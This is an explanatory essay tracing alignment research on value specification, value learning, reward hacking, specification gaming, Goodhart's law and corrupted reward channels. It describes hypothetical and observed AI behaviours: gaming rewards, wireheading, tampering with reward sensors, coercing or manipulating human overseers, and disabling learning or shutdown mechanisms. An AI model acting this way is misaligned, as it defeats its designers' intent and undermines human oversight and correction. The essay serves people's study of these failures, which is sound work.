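Muehlhauser and Helm admitted that these were appeals to intuition and that they had left many theories untested, including Kantian and contractarian ones. For firmer evidence, they turned to psychology. In one experiment, men chose the more attractive of two photographed faces, and the researchers sometimes secretly handed them the other photograph. Few noticed, and the rest readily explained why they preferred the face they had just rejected. The experiment is good evidence that people describe their own preferences badly, and so would write them down badly, but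 it is weaker evidence that the preferences themselves are complex.

They suggested extrapolating what people would value under ideal conditions, as Yudkowsky had proposed in 2004. They rejected teaching a machine ethics from examples, citing the tank-detecting network that had learned to recognize the weather instead, and concluded that "goal system designs must be explicit to be safe". Two years later, their institute proposed that machines learn values from examples.

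### Value loading

Daniel Dewey had already described a machine of this kind in a 2011 paper, "Learning What to Value". Dewey argued that a reinforcement learner's goal is to maximize reward, which is not a human goal, and proposed an agent that is uncertain about its utility function. Such a "value learner" considers many candidate utility functions and uses evidence to judge how likely each is to be the right one. In the form that the philosopher Nick Bostrom later discussed, it chooses the action a that maximizes

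Σ_w P(w | E, a) Σ_U U(w) P(U is right | w),

where w ranges over the ways the world might turn out, E is the evidence so far, and U ranges over the candidates.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) made "value loading" the general name for getting values into a machine. Petersen's *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016) quotes the book's argument against programming values by hand. Programming languages have no built-in term for happiness, so a programmer would have to define it, ultimately in terms of mathematical operators and memory addresses. Bostrom thought that doing this for a complete set of human goals was "hopelessly out of reach". The book also introduced the term "perverse instantiation" for fulfilling a goal literally while defeating its intention. For example, a machine told to make people smile might paralyze their facial muscles into a smile.

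Petersen argues that goals other than human values are also hard to specify. Even "maximize paperclips" leaves open whether staples count, or clips 20 nanometers long, or clips in a world with no paper left. If so, part of the difficulty attributed to encoding human values applies to almost any goal stated in ordinary words.

The hardest part of using Dewey's formula is still specifying what makes a utility function the right one and what would count as evidence for it, and Petersen observes that this moves most of the problem back a step. Being uncertain between several utility functions also protects less than it seems to. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a value learner is 99% sure that human flourishing is what matters and gives a 1% chance that it is the number of smiling objects. Helping people yields 10 units of flourishing and 10 smiles, while a factory of smiling dolls yields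 no flourishing and a million smiles. Weighted by probability, helping scores 10 and the factory scores 10,000. The factory would lose if the designers capped flourishing and smiles at 10 each, but the formula contains no rule for putting two utility functions on a common scale.

### What "value specification" covered

MIRI's first research agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), sets out three challenges: building an agent that reliably pursues whatever goals it has, specifying beneficial goals formally, and ensuring that the agent lets its programmers correct their mistakes. The section on the second challenge, "Value specification", is about two pages long. Reliable agents get about five pages, and this was the area where Soares and Fallenstein saw the most questions that researchers could start on immediately.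 They assumed that human values are complex, but most of the work they proposed was on problems that would arise with any goal.

A second MIRI agenda, by Taylor and colleagues (2016), contrasted value specification with "error tolerance", which means designing systems to avoid large side effects and bad incentives even when their objective is somewhat wrong. This roughly matches the contrast between the encoding and robustness claims, although error tolerance also includes designing machines to accept correction.

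Soares and Fallenstein ruled out hand-coding even for narrow tasks. In their example, a superintelligent system cures cancer by stealing resources, covering the biosphere with robotic laboratories and kidnapping test subjects. Its operators meant "cure cancer without doing anything bad", but what counts as bad depends on a great deal of shared culture and background knowledge.

*The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) makes the argument more fully, using Hibbard's 2001 proposal as its example. Outcomes can differ in how many human-shaped objects show signs of happiness, how large those objects are, and how much they matter morally. In all of human experience, size and moral importance have barely varied, because nearly everything that looks like a happy human is a happy human. A machine that maximizes only the number of objects has no reason to hold the other two steady. Given 70 tonnes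 of material, it would make a billion figures weighing 0.07 grams each rather than 1,000 bodies of 70 kilograms. Soares quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's more general point that when an objective depends on only k of n variables, optimizing it will often push the remaining ones to extreme values.

Soares attributes the problem to a goal that lacks information about the variables that matter, which is the encoding claim. But as in Yudkowsky's wishes essay, the omission does harm only when a search reaches far outside ordinary experience, so the argument also needs the robustness claim. Soares does not try to separate the two claims.

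Like Yudkowsky, Soares expected patches to fail, because the machine would take the nearest route still open. Soares cited an experiment by Bird and Layzell (2002) as evidence that a search can find routes its designers missed. They used a simple genetic algorithm to try to evolve an oscillator circuit, and it turned the tracks on a circuit board into a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby computers.

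The alternative was to have a machine learn to rate outcomes from labeled examples, just as engineers build systems that learn to recognize cats in videos because nobody can write a rule for doing so. Soares warned that the machine might learn a wrong concept that fits all the examples, as in *Magical Categories*, because nobody thought to include a smiling robot and label it worthless. Soares and Fallenstein wrote that covering every relevant aspect of value in a training set is hard for the same reason that specifying value directly is hard. A machine could ask about the gaps, but it might spend a week asking about wind and another about elevation, and not ask whether people need brains until long after its programmers had lost interest. Tests offer limited reassurance because the testers will probably overlook the same things as the trainers.

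One difficulty Soares describes arises even when the goal is simple. Suppose programmers want a machine to produce diamond, which they define as carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. The machine then replaces its atomic physics with a theory of protons, neutrons and electrons. Atoms are not basic objects in the new model, so the definition may no longer refer to anything.

A system that is learning values may also prefer to stop learning them. If it rates smiling robots highly and predicts that more training will lower that rating, it can get more smiling robots by removing its own learning mechanism. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) identifies this as a major difference between learning values and learning facts, because the learner already has some values while it acquires others, and those values can give it a reason to manipulate the process.

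### Why understanding was not enough

Both MIRI papers state that it is not sufficient for a machine to be intelligent enough to work out what its operators intended. Their example is contraception. People have learned that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, and they have not concluded that contraceptives are abhorrent. Likewise, a machine might understand its makers perfectly and have no motive to do as they wished. (This point became central to the later quarrel over what these texts had meant.)

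Soares did see a use for a machine's understanding of people, since a machine with a good model of them could probably infer that they care more about brains than about breezes. In what he calls a "do what I mean" architecture, designers might mark part of the machine's world model as "the operator", extract the operator's preferences from that part, and have the machine act on them. This might eventually cover the full complexity of human value without anyone having to write it down, but the machine could also raise its score by changing the operator into someone easier to please. A ban on influencing the operator would not work, because even asking a question influences the person who answers. A similar problem arises if the machine looks for moral arguments that its operators would accept on reflection. Persuasive arguments among people are often valid, but a superintelligent search for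 the most persuasive argument may find one that is invalid and nearly irresistible. In both cases the encoding problem is largely solved, but a good proxy for human values still fails when it is optimized hard.

Rob Bensinger's 2013 post "The genie knows, but doesn't care" is about the same gap. Bensinger distinguishes the "seed", the early program that people write, from the superintelligence it becomes by rewriting itself. Programmers must write the seed's utility function while they still understand human values imperfectly, so they fill it with criteria that seem to them good indicators of those values. The superintelligence later understands human values better than they did, but it still judges every change to itself by the criteria it started with. It therefore follows the flawed objective exactly and disregards what people meant by it, because their meaning was never part of the objective.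 It also has no reason to obey a spoken command unless its utility function gives it one.

Bensinger was answering critics such as Richard Loosemore, who argued that a machine too confused to tell human pleasure from a dopamine drip would never become powerful. Bensinger replied that a superintelligence could write a correct utility function, but the programmers need that function before the superintelligence exists. This reply is strong against a design whose goals are fixed in code before the machine knows much. It is weaker against a design that acquires knowledge first and goals afterwards, although Bensinger doubted that even a full theory of meaning would make it easy to give such a machine its goals.

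### Could a machine reason its way to good goals?

Petersen raised a different objection. If complex goals are impossible to program in advance, a machine has to learn them, but learning a final goal looks paradoxical. A machine can learn that mining ore is a useful subgoal by checking whether mining leads to more paperclips. But if it revises its final goal to meet some standard, that standard was its real final goal all along, and if it revises the goal without a standard, the change is arbitrary and it has learned nothing. Petersen proposed coherence as the standard. The machine would fit its beliefs and its vague goals together, with all of them open to revision, as people do when they work out what they really want.

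Petersen then argues that coherence leads to ethics. Software can copy and modify itself, so a machine will find no sharp line between its future self and a descendant. It will direct its successors toward its own goals and recognize that its designers directed it toward theirs. The designers' purposes are therefore relevant to what its own goals are, and the same reasoning extends to other people. A paperclip maximizer would conclude that it should make useful paperclips. Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical in this way at about 30%. In *Fully Autonomous AI*, Totschnig (2020) also disputes the assumption of a fixed final goal, arguing that an intelligent system could change its goals based on a nuanced understanding of them.

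Those who disagree appeal to the orthogonality thesis, which holds that nearly any level of intelligence can go with nearly any final goal. Derek Parfit imagined a man who doesn't care about pain on any future Tuesday. Bostrom replies that such a man could be irrational in some full sense and still be excellent at choosing means to his ends. Petersen answers with the philosopher Sharon Street's version of the case, in which a woman with this indifference books a painful operation for Tuesday, knows that she will refuse when the day comes, and must hire thugs to drag her there.

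That answer counts against goals that keep reversing, but a paperclip maximizer's goal stays the same. Petersen also cites Allan Gibbard's example of a perfectly coherent Caligula who wants as much suffering as possible. The argument's weakest step is from a machine's goals back to its makers' purposes, where the contraception example applies. Natural selection has no real intentions, so the analogy is loose, but people who know what shaped them do not usually feel bound by it. Petersen also concedes that the argument would not apply to a goal simple enough to state exactly, such as making clips of a given alloy and shape.

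### Edge instantiation and Goodhart's curse

In 2015 and 2016 Yudkowsky wrote much of the alignment material on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles. Two of its entries come close to stating the robustness claim directly. *Edge instantiation* observes that the best solution to an optimization problem tends to lie at an extreme edge of the possibilities. For most utility functions people might write or teach, the maximum will therefore be a "weird extreme". The entry argues that ambiguity alone does not explain this. A machine that picked at random among the many things that count as smiles might well pick an ordinary one, but a machine that maximizes the number of smiles will systematically pick the smallest.

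Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* gives a statistical reason to expect such errors. Let V be the true value of an option and U the proxy. An optimizer that chooses the option with the highest U favors options with a high V, but it also favors options where U overestimates V. The same thing happens at auctions, where the winning bidder is likely to be someone who overestimated the item's value.

Suppose that U = V + e, where V and the error e are independent and both follow a standard normal distribution. On average, half the score of the option with the highest U is then error. The best of 1,000 options has an average U of about 4.6 and an average V of about 2.3, while for the best of a million the figures are about 6.9 and 3.4. A larger search increases both the overestimate and the true value, so in this mild case the optimizer's users get less than they expected but are still better off. The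 search does real harm only if the error can grow much larger than the differences in value, or if the options with the largest errors are bad. The smile examples are meant to show that both can happen.

The edge instantiation entry lists the complexity of values among its premises. If human values were very simple, programmers could specify them in full, and the most extreme solution would be exactly what people wanted. The robustness claim would then depend on the encoding claim. Soares's diamond example counts against this dependence, because the machine loses track of its goal even though the goal is simple. Some of the entry's own remedies also count against it. One remedy is to build a machine whose goals cover everything people care about, but the others, which limit how hard the machine optimizes or how much it affects the world, might work even if its goals remained incomplete.

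### Mickey Mouse's broom

MIRI's *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome* is the transcript of a talk that Soares (2017) gave at Google. Its main example comes from the film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron with water and the broom floods the workshop. Soares supposes that Mickey gave the broom a utility function that returns 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. The broom searches through the available actions and takes one with a high expected score.

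Soares names two difficulties. The first is that Mickey cares about more than the cauldron. His own utility function also gives −10 for a flooded workshop, +0.2 if the result is funny, −1,000,000 if someone dies, "and a whole lot more". The second is that the broom maximizes its expected score. Even though the score can't exceed 1, a broom that is 99.9% sure the cauldron is full can still raise that probability by guarding against a leak or a misjudged brim. The table shows what happens if a flood raises it to 99.99%, ignoring humor.

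| Plan | Chance that the cauldron is full | Broom's expected score | Mickey's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fill it and stop | 99.9% | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Keep pouring until the workshop floods | 99.99% | 0.9999 | −9.0001 |

The broom floods the workshop to gain 0.0009. Adding the −10 penalty for floods would prevent that, but the broom would still look for another way to gain the same 0.0009, and Mickey would need to have penalized that too. If the broom stopped at 99.9%, most of the terms he left out would never matter. The missing terms and the broom's pursuit of tiny gains make each other worse, and completely solving either problem would prevent this flood.

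Mickey might also want a button that suspends the broom. Suppose he gives it one utility function for normal work and another, for when someone has pressed the button, that rewards being suspended. The broom will then try to cause or prevent the press, whichever promises the higher score. To remove that incentive, the designer can add a constant to the second function,

θ = max E[U_normal] − max E[U_suspend],

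so that the best achievable score is the same either way. Soares reports that this makes the broom behave as if nobody will ever press the button. It leaves the button alone, but it would also approve an update that deleted the button's code as useless. Both functions take only the values 0 and 1, so the complexity of human values has no part in this problem.

Later in the talk, Soares divided the critical work differently, into designing a process that learns the right objective and correctly connecting the machine's search for actions to that objective. He thought the search part contained the most neglected and important safety problems. He again cited evolution as evidence, since it selected brains strictly for genetic fitness and produced people who value love, justice and good food. He expected training to produce the same kind of mismatch in AI systems by default. This is the motivation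 claim, and Soares ranked it above the problem of specifying values even though he directed the institute best known for arguing that values are complex.

Soares also argues that better understanding will not repair such an error. False beliefs limit what a system can achieve and lower its score on its own objective, so it has an incentive to correct them. A wrong objective does not lower that score or limit the system's abilities. The argument assumes that the system already pursues a definite objective, and it includes no estimate of how often training will produce a wrong one.

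### Inferring goals from behavior

Academic work on value learning began from inverse reinforcement learning, which Ng and Russell introduced in 2000. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and finds a good policy. The inverse method starts with an observed policy π* and looks for a reward function R under which no alternative does better:

J_R(π*) ≥ J_R(π) for every policy π.

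Setting R to zero everywhere is always a solution, because both sides are then zero and any behavior is optimal. Ng and Russell therefore added criteria, such as preferring rewards under which the observed behavior beats its alternatives by a wide margin.

Soares and Fallenstein called the method a good start, but Soares objected that it defined preferences over observations. Suppose an operator asks a machine to hide a friend who is in danger. The machine abandons the friend, reports that all is well, and uses the resources it saved to improve the operator's life. This outcome is better than hiding the friend if it is judged only by what the operator observes.

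"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" (2016), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, models value learning as a game in which a human and a robot share a reward function that only the human knows. A robot that watches someone make coffee should learn to bring that person coffee, not to get coffee for itself. Because both players benefit when the robot learns, the human has a reason to teach. The best way to teach may differ from the best way to do the task, but standard inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the human is simply doing the task well.

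A 2016 article in Scientific American explained why uncertainty of this kind might also solve the off-switch problem. Suppose a robot thinks that a plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to people and a 40% chance of being worth −20. Acting at once has an expected value of −2, and doing nothing has a value of 0. If the robot first proposes the plan to a person who knows its worth and can switch the robot off, the person will stop a bad plan, and the expected value is 6. The robot so has a reason to keep the switch working. This benefit disappears once the robot is certain of the plan's worth, and it depends on the person's choices reflecting what they value.

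Paul Christiano questioned that last assumption in the 2015 post "The easy goal inference problem is still hard". In the easy version of the problem, a system has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do in every possible situation, and only has to find a reasonable account of what that person wants. (*What is ambitious value learning?* later framed the specification problem similarly, as defining the behavior we would want even if computing it took infinite resources.) Christiano argued that this is still hard because people make mistakes. To infer goals from behavior, a system needs a model of those mistakes, and with a crude model it will treat some of them as preferences. Even a model that predicts behavior perfectly may not identify the goals behind it, since it can predict that someone will lose at chess without revealing whether they were trying to win.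 A system that cannot distinguish mistakes from goals can imitate people but has no basis for improving on what they do.

Armstrong and Mindermann proved a stronger result in "Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (2018). They treat a person's policy as π = p(R), where R is what the person wants and p is a "planner" that turns wants into actions, with whatever biases the person has. At least three quite different pairs produce the same policy:

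- R gives 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else, and p always picks the action with the highest reward.
- R gives −1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else, and p always picks the action with the lowest reward.
- R is zero everywhere, and p produces π regardless.

The person maximizes reward in the first case, minimizes it in the second and is indifferent in the third, and we can't tell which is right by observing more behavior. Preferring simple explanations doesn't help either. Each of these pairs takes only slightly more code than π itself, and the true pair must also generate π, so its code can't be much shorter than theirs.

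People attribute goals to one another all the time, using assumptions about what a mistake looks like, so the result does not show that human preferences are unknowable. Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that a machine needs some such assumptions from outside the behavioral data. These assumptions might be short. In 2012, Muehlhauser and Helm had proposed using neuroscience to separate the brain's goal-directed valuations from its habits, and counting choices driven by habit as deviations from what a person really wants. The theorem therefore narrows the encoding claim. The obstacle it identifies is the need for assumptions that no amount of recorded behavior can supply, rather than the length of a description of human values.

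In practice, a designer can sidestep the problem by asking people to judge what a system does and treating their judgments as the definition of what they want. MIRI's 2016 talk *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* describes a system that writes stories and is rewarded according to how good a person thinks they are. This works only if the judge understands the system's actions well enough to score them correctly, and a system much smarter than the judge might be able to manipulate the score.

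## Machine learning researchers describe reward hacking, 2016 to 2019

In 2016, while MIRI was still publishing agendas on value specification, researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley began to treat bad rewards as an engineering problem in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the source of the office-cleaning robot. The paper is about accidents, which Amodei and colleagues defined as unintended and harmful behavior that may emerge from the poor design of real AI systems. They observed that much public discussion of accidents had been about extreme scenarios, "such as the risk of misspecified objective functions in superintelligent agents", and cited Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. They thought people could discuss accidents productively without such scenarios, which can lead to imprecise speculation. They credited this complaint to two critics, Ernest Davis and Neil Lawrence.

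The emphasis and audience changed more than the people or ideas did. Amodei and colleagues expected the problems they described to matter more as AI systems became more capable. One of them, Paul Christiano, had written about goal inference the year before. The paper's acknowledgments include Daniel Dewey, who had proposed value learners, and Jessica Taylor, the lead author of MIRI's second agenda. Amodei and colleagues also used the same example as Soares, the evolved circuit that turned into a radio.

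### Something left out

The paper sorts accidents by where the design went wrong. A designer may write the wrong objective, may have a good objective that is impractical to check often, or may have the right objective but a system that learns badly from it. The paper divides wrong objectives into negative side effects, such as the broken vase, and reward hacking, such as the disabled vision. In reward hacking, a clever, easy solution formally satisfies the objective but "perverts the spirit of the designer's intent".

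The discussion of side effects in Amodei and colleagues' paper still attributes the difficulty to encoding human values. They wrote that the designer of a robot that breaks a vase should have formalized something closer to "perform task X subject to common-sense constraints on the environment". Nobody knows how to write those constraints down in full, just as Yudkowsky could not fully specify the wish about the burning building.

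Amodei and colleagues hoped that one general penalty for changing the environment might replace a list of specific ones. A painting robot and a cleaning robot have different jobs, for example, but neither should knock over furniture. They also thought such a penalty would tend to discourage harm, because people have already arranged their surroundings more or less as they like them, so a random change is more likely to be bad than good.

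"Change" is hard to define. A robot penalized for any difference between the room's present and initial states would also resist changes that people make. Comparing the room with how it would look if the robot had done nothing avoids this, but doing nothing is unsafe for a robot that is carrying a heavy box. Another option is to penalize "empowerment", a measure of how much information the robot's possible actions carry about what happens next. But a button that cuts the power to a million houses counts as only one bit, because the robot can either press it or not. A robot with this penalty might also destroy a vase to remove the option of breaking it later. That robot would be gaming the penalty, so a method meant to avoid encoding people's values would run into the robustness problem again.

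### Six ways to game a reward

Amodei and colleagues listed six sources of reward hacking. One was *partially observed goals*. A cleaning robot, for example, can confirm that an office is clean only through imperfect sensors, so designers reward it based on the messes it observes. If it is rewarded for seeing no messes, it can earn the reward by closing its eyes. In principle, a reward based on the robot's actions and observations can always be made equivalent to the true objective, but such a reward is often too complicated to use.

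*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) lists several causes of reward hacking. One is complexity, since complicated systems have more bugs and an agent with more strategies has more ways to exploit them. For example, an agent could in principle run arbitrary code from inside the game Super Mario. Another cause is abstract rewards, which refer to concepts that a machine has to learn. If a neural network judges whether an office is clean, some inputs will fool it. A third is Goodhart's law. A cleaning robot's success might ordinarily be proportional to the bleach it uses, but a robot rewarded for using bleach may pour it down the drain.

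In *feedback loops*, part of the objective reinforces itself. If a program shows popular advertisements in larger type, they become even more popular, and a small early lead becomes permanent. *Environmental embedding* means that a physical device computes the reward, and a capable enough agent could tamper with it. For example, a game-playing agent might alter the sensor that counts the score. Such tampering is called wireheading, and it is most worrying when a person gives the reward, because the agent has an incentive to coerce them.

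Only the problem with abstract rewards depends on the goal being hard to put into code. Any of the other five could arise even with a very simple goal.

Amodei and colleagues argued that these cases share general causes, such as partial observation, that make the right objective hard for anyone to choose, so research on the causes could help every designer. They were answering the objection that each case is one designer's mistake, which a better objective would fix. They admitted that in simple systems the problems may not occur or may be easy to correct. For example, a company that notices a broken feedback loop in its advertising loses some revenue only for a while. But they expected more trouble from agents that act over long periods, because an agent that has found an easy source of reward has no reason to stop using it.

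"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) proposed ten partial remedies for reward hacking, none of which was expected to solve the problem. Designers could cap the reward, which would discourage improbable strategies with enormous payoffs but would not stop a cleaning robot from closing its eyes to avoid seeing a mess. They could combine several rewards, though the agent might find one way to exploit them all. They could also leave a loophole on purpose and stop any agent that used it.

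### A bicycle, a theorem and a delusion box

An earlier case in reinforcement learning supported the argument for general causes. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride to a goal. An agent can take a very long time to reach a distant goal by chance, so they added rewards along the way, a technique called reward shaping. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding toward the goal but did not punish it for riding away, so it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters around the starting point.

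Klassen's seminar slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) give a simple version of the problem. A bicycle stands in a row of four places that leads to a goal. Each move gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 for each move toward the goal. A move forward now gives 2 and a move back still gives −1, so the bicycle gains 1 every time it goes forward and back again. By repeating this forever, it can collect more reward than it would by reaching the goal.

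Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which added rewards are safe. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds to each move from s to s′ the reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

If the four places have potentials 0, 3, 6 and 9 and nothing is discounted, a move forward adds 3 and a move back subtracts 3. A round trip then costs 2, exactly as it did before the designer added anything. With discounting, the added rewards over an endless run sum to

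F₀ + γF₁ + γ²F₂ + … = −Φ(s₀),

because each potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The total depends only on the starting state, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount and the best policy stays the best. Ng and colleagues also proved the converse: without further assumptions about the environment, any other kind of added reward can make a worse policy optimal.

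They traced several well-known "bugs" in shaping to this one cause, which gave a general explanation and remedy for what had looked like separate design mistakes. Amodei and colleagues hoped to find the same for reward hacking as a whole. However, the theorem helps only if the reward was correct before anyone added to it. The bicycle's designers knew what they wanted and could state it, so the difficulty of encoding human values does not explain what went wrong. More than twenty years later, *ELLA* (2021), a paper on learning from language, cited the bicycle as a case of reward hacking and capped its own bonuses to prevent such loops.

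The theoretical literature had concentrated on wireheading. In 2011, Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, gave idealized agents a "delusion box", a program that can rewrite whatever the environment sends before the agent observes it. A reinforcement learner would use the box to give itself the maximum reward of 1 at every step. Suppose that it assigns probability P to the existence of such a box and expects an average reward r̄ per step without using it. Using the box is worth at least P per step, while leaving it alone is worth at most P r̄ + (1 − P). The agent therefore uses the box, at the latest, once

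P > 1/(2 − r̄),

which is two chances in three if r̄ is 0.5.

An agent with a fixed goal would use the delusion box to fake the observations that count as success, and an agent rewarded for correct predictions would use it to feed itself a predictable sequence. Only a knowledge-seeking agent would not keep using the box, because invented observations would teach it nothing about the world. Ring and Orseau also considered an environment that can overwrite the agent's code. In that environment, under conditions they called reasonable, a reinforcement learner with a delusion box behaves exactly like an agent whose only task is to survive. These results do not depend on complex values, since the reward is a single number.

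Ring and Orseau modeled their agents on AIXI, a mathematical ideal that no computer can run, and offered "arguments" rather than rigorous proofs. Amodei and colleagues wanted to use the delusion box in experiments. They suggested attaching it to ordinary training environments or, better, building simulations with physics detailed enough that an agent could distort the light reaching its own sensors.

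### What a boat race shows about human values

In December 2016, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described the best-known real case in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild*. It involved an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game that gives points for hitting targets along the route but does not directly reward progress around the course. The OpenAI team had included the game in an internal benchmark, assuming that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets just as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but on average the agent scored 20% more than human players.

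Clark and Amodei concluded that designers often find it hard or impossible to "capture exactly what we want an agent to do". The boat is poor evidence for the encoding claim, which this conclusion resembles. People wanted the boat to finish quickly and preferably ahead of the others. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, suggested that the true reward might depend on the boat's final position or its time. A programmer with access to the race results could write such a reward in a line or two. The team used the score because the game already supplied it. Clark and Amodei also thought that a very small amount of human feedback might have kept the agent from going in circles, which would be unlikely if the goal were too complex to convey.

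The boat is better evidence for the robustness claim, although OpenAI did not report how well the score tracked racing among human players. It probably tracked racing quite well, because people who play the game normally collect targets as they race. If so, the score was accurate on ordinary play and failed on a strategy that only a wider search found.

The boat example still supports an indirect argument about human values. If experienced researchers chose a bad proxy for a goal as simple as winning a race, they are unlikely to do better with a goal that is harder to state. This argument is reasonable, but it implies that complexity worsens the problem rather than causing it.

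Later writers classified the boat differently. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, called the targets a badly designed shaping reward. The theorem of Ng and colleagues rules out such targets as safe shaping, since a boat that returns to where it started should gain nothing on balance. But by OpenAI's account, there was no correct reward for finishing that the targets had been added to, so a shaping theorem could not have fixed the reward. Everitt and colleagues instead treated the points in the lagoon as false readings of a true reward of zero. The boat is still used in teaching, and Broadview Press's *Case Study* (2025) asks students how they would detect such behavior in other systems.

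### The list of specification gaming

In April 2018 Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, posted a list of about 30 such cases, with references, and invited others to send in more. The list had grown to around 60 when Krakovna and colleagues discussed it in 2020. They defined specification gaming as behavior that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In one case a robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward was the height of the red block's bottom face when the arm was not touching it, and the arm turned the block upside down instead of stacking it.

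As in the vase example, this reward leaves something out. Krakovna and colleagues pointed out that a fuller version would also require the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. These two missing conditions are far less than the "entire human morality" of Yudkowsky's essay.

Many entries come from evolutionary computation, in which a program generates variations and keeps those with the highest scores. Hackaday's *The Naughty AIs That Gamed The System* (2018) highlighted an algorithm that was meant to evolve fast-moving creatures but instead produced very tall ones that gained speed by falling over. In another entry, an evolved program for landing aircraft created forces so large that they overflowed in the simulator and were recorded as zero, which earned a perfect score. Krakovna and colleagues argued that such bugs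 matter outside simulators too, because the underlying problem is a false assumption the designer never thought to check. For example, a program that manages traffic could exploit a security hole in the routing system.

The list mixes failures that have different causes. Hackaday also mentioned a system that seemed to tell poisonous mushrooms from edible ones, but had learned only that the two kinds appeared in alternating order. Another system rated skin lesions as more likely to be cancerous if the photograph included a ruler. Both systems learned a cue that happened to accompany the right answer, like the tank detector that learned the weather, rather than finding a surprising way to raise their scores. The list also gives little indication of how common such failures are, since nobody counted the rewards that worked. Clark and Amodei wrote that using an imperfect proxy often works well.

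Krakovna and colleagues noted that whether a loophole counts as a failure depends on someone's purpose. To a researcher who uses a game to compare learning algorithms, an agent that finds a loophole has solved the problem as set. The same inventiveness produced Move 37, which surprised human experts when the program AlphaGo played it against Lee Sedol. They also stated the robustness claim, that if a specification is slightly wrong, a very good algorithm might find an intricate unintended solution that a poorer one would miss. But their conclusion lists three challenges, and the first, capturing the human concept of a task faithfully in a reward function, is a problem of encoding. The other two are avoiding mistaken assumptions and preventing tampering with the reward.

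### Four variants of Goodhart's law

Amodei and colleagues had listed Goodhart's law as one of six sources of reward hacking. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) studied the law in general and divided it into four mechanisms, which Garrabrant had first proposed in a December 2017 post. In their basic model, a decision-maker cares about a goal G but can measure only a proxy M, and accepts every state where M is at least some threshold c. Raising c means optimizing harder. The examples in the table, which concern the connection between height and basketball, come from MIRI's announcement of the paper, *New paper* (2018).

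| Variant | Why the proxy fails | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing a high proxy also chooses a large error | A random 7-foot person probably plays worse than the best player, who is 6'3" |
| Extremal | Extreme values of the proxy occur in unusual conditions | The tallest person on record, at 8'11", needed leg braces to walk |
| Causal | The proxy goes along with the goal but does not produce it | Someone who wants to be taller takes up basketball |
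| Adversarial | Other people have their own reasons to raise the proxy | Aspiring players lie about their height |

Manheim and Garrabrant called the regressional effect the most fundamental because no inexact measure can avoid it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes it as the easiest kind to beat ("just use Bayes!"). Both descriptions are right. In the calculation on Arbital, half of a high score was error, and anyone who knows this can halve the scores and stop being disappointed. But halving every score leaves the options in the same order, so the highest-scoring option was already the best choice. This supports an objection in *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, which questions whether Goodhart's law was originally about the regressional effect. The post also finds the adversarial category too broad to be very useful.

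El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the harm done by the gap between the goal and the measure depends decisively on the tail of its distribution, meaning how often very large gaps occur. When they are common enough, optimizing the measure further becomes useless for the goal, or even harmful. With the normal distribution used on Arbital, which has thin tails, a wider search still found better options.

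The extremal variant is closer to what alignment researchers feared. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguished two forms of it. In the first, the proxy leaves out factors that are too small to notice in ordinary conditions but become large under optimization. In the second, the relationship between the proxy and the goal changes, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than it was built to withstand. *Embedded Agency* calls the extremal variant "especially scary" because a system's behavior can change sharply with little or no warning.

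The goal in this scheme can be simple or complex, such as basketball ability or human flourishing. But omitting a factor can cause an extremal failure, so a value too complex to encode fully is one possible cause among several. *Embedded Agency* makes this connection explicit. It discusses Goodhart's law as an amplifier of misspecification in value loading, and it names "We don't know what we want" as one of the main problems there.

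### When the reward signal itself is false

Everitt and colleagues gave the problem a formal model. Every state s has a true reward Ṙ(s) between 0 and 1, but the agent observes

R̂(s) = C_s(Ṙ(s)),

where C_s is a corruption function that may differ from state to state. In most states the observed reward equals the true one. In the lagoon the true reward is 0 and the observed reward is high. The same model covers a house robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower, an agent that hijacks its reward channel, and an agent that misreads what its human supervisor's actions reveal about their preferences.

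They measured failure by regret, which is how much less true reward an agent collects than the best possible agent that knows which world it is in. Their first theorem shows that if any true reward and any corruption are possible, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst agent. The proof pairs each world with a mirror image in which each true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption function compensates, so that the agent observes the same rewards. The agent therefore acts the same way in both worlds, and over t steps its true rewards in the two add up to t, so doing better in one means doing worse in the other. A robot that suspects its shower reward is false can bake cakes instead, but it can't rule out that the cake reward is the false one.

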